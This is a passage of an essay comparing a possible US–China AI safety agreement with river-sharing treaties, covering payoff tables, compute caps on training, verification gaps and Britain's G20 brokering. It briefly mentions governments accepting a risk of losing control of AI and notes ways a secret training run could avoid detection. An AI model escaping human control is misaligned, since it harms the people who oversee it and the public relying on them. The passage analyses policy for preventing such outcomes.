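| 10% | 0 | −60 | Both hold back without any payment |

At a risk of 10 per cent, the leader no longer needs a side payment to sign. The bargain therefore depends mainly on what each government believes the risk to be, which is harder to settle than a river's flow. If the leader believes the risk is 2 per cent and the laggard believes it is 10, the laggard would have to pay the leader between 60 and 80 for restraint that the laggard thinks is in the leader's own interest.

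Fear of disaster also does not guarantee that the leader will comply. Suppose the leader secretly continues while the laggard holds back, halving the risk from 10 per cent to 5. The leader can then expect 100 − 50 = 50, more than the 20 it gets by complying. On a river, the victim of cheating can retaliate the next season, but a state that secretly moved far ahead in AI might be beyond retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues add that governments may accept even a double-digit risk of losing control if they think the alternative is to fall behind a rival. An agreement would therefore depend heavily on detecting violations early.

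### What a gauge can measure

River gauges can measure the water that a treaty divides. An AI agreement would have to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training them. Scher and colleagues therefore propose limiting the number of operations used in training. They chose this limit because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide.

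The draft limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s. At half their rated speed, 16 of these chips perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and would need four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a secret run of that size on one such cluster is impractical. But the draft also forbids more than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model, which the same chips could do in about five months.

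Better training methods are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in just over four years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would match one that uses 10²⁶ today. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) gives a later estimate of about six per year, which would shorten the time to about two and a half years.

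In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent gains in capability have come mostly from algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so counting chips remains useful, but a cap on training alone would become less effective every year.

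That is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research too. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. But a small team with a new idea does not need a large building. Without China's help, satellites showed how full its Mekong reservoirs were. They can also find a data centre without its owner's help, but they cannot show which methods the owner is using. Independent tests of finished models would help, although a developer can withhold its best one.

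### Who could broker an agreement

The World Bank could broker the Indus treaty because it had money, engineers and a plan that both sides could accept. The United States and China do not need anyone else's money, and so far they have mostly talked to each other directly about AI. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

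*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that, according to some proposals, a treaty between two states is more feasible in the short term than one among many. But *Governing dual-use technologies* warns that such agreements can break down when relations worsen, as the American-Russian nuclear treaties did after Russia invaded Ukraine. The incident channel is probably the most useful thing the United States and China have agreed on, and it costs little to run. China's river data for India also cost little to provide, but China stopped sending it during a border standoff. The United States and China could protect the channel by agreeing in advance to keep it open during disputes over trade or Taiwan.

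Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented the country as an honest broker in September, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

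These aims require much less of a leading state than Scher and colleagues' draft does. The United States could accept all four without giving up its lead, and countries with no advanced models of their own would learn more about the risks they face. Britain can also supply experts. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models, and Burnham has offered its help to other countries. On the Indus, neutral engineers were useful even when the two governments distrusted each other. However, the institute cannot oblige a government to act on its test results.

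Britain has no equivalent of the fund that paid for Pakistan's canals, and China may not regard a close American ally as neutral. Ethiopia had similar doubts about the United States in the Nile dispute. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China. But Trump told foreign leaders in November that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before it passes its own AI law, so for now it is asking other states to accept principles that it has not put into a dedicated law.

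Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, also lists pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles. Britain's presidency lasts one year, while the World Bank needed more than eight years to get from the first Indus talks to a signed treaty.
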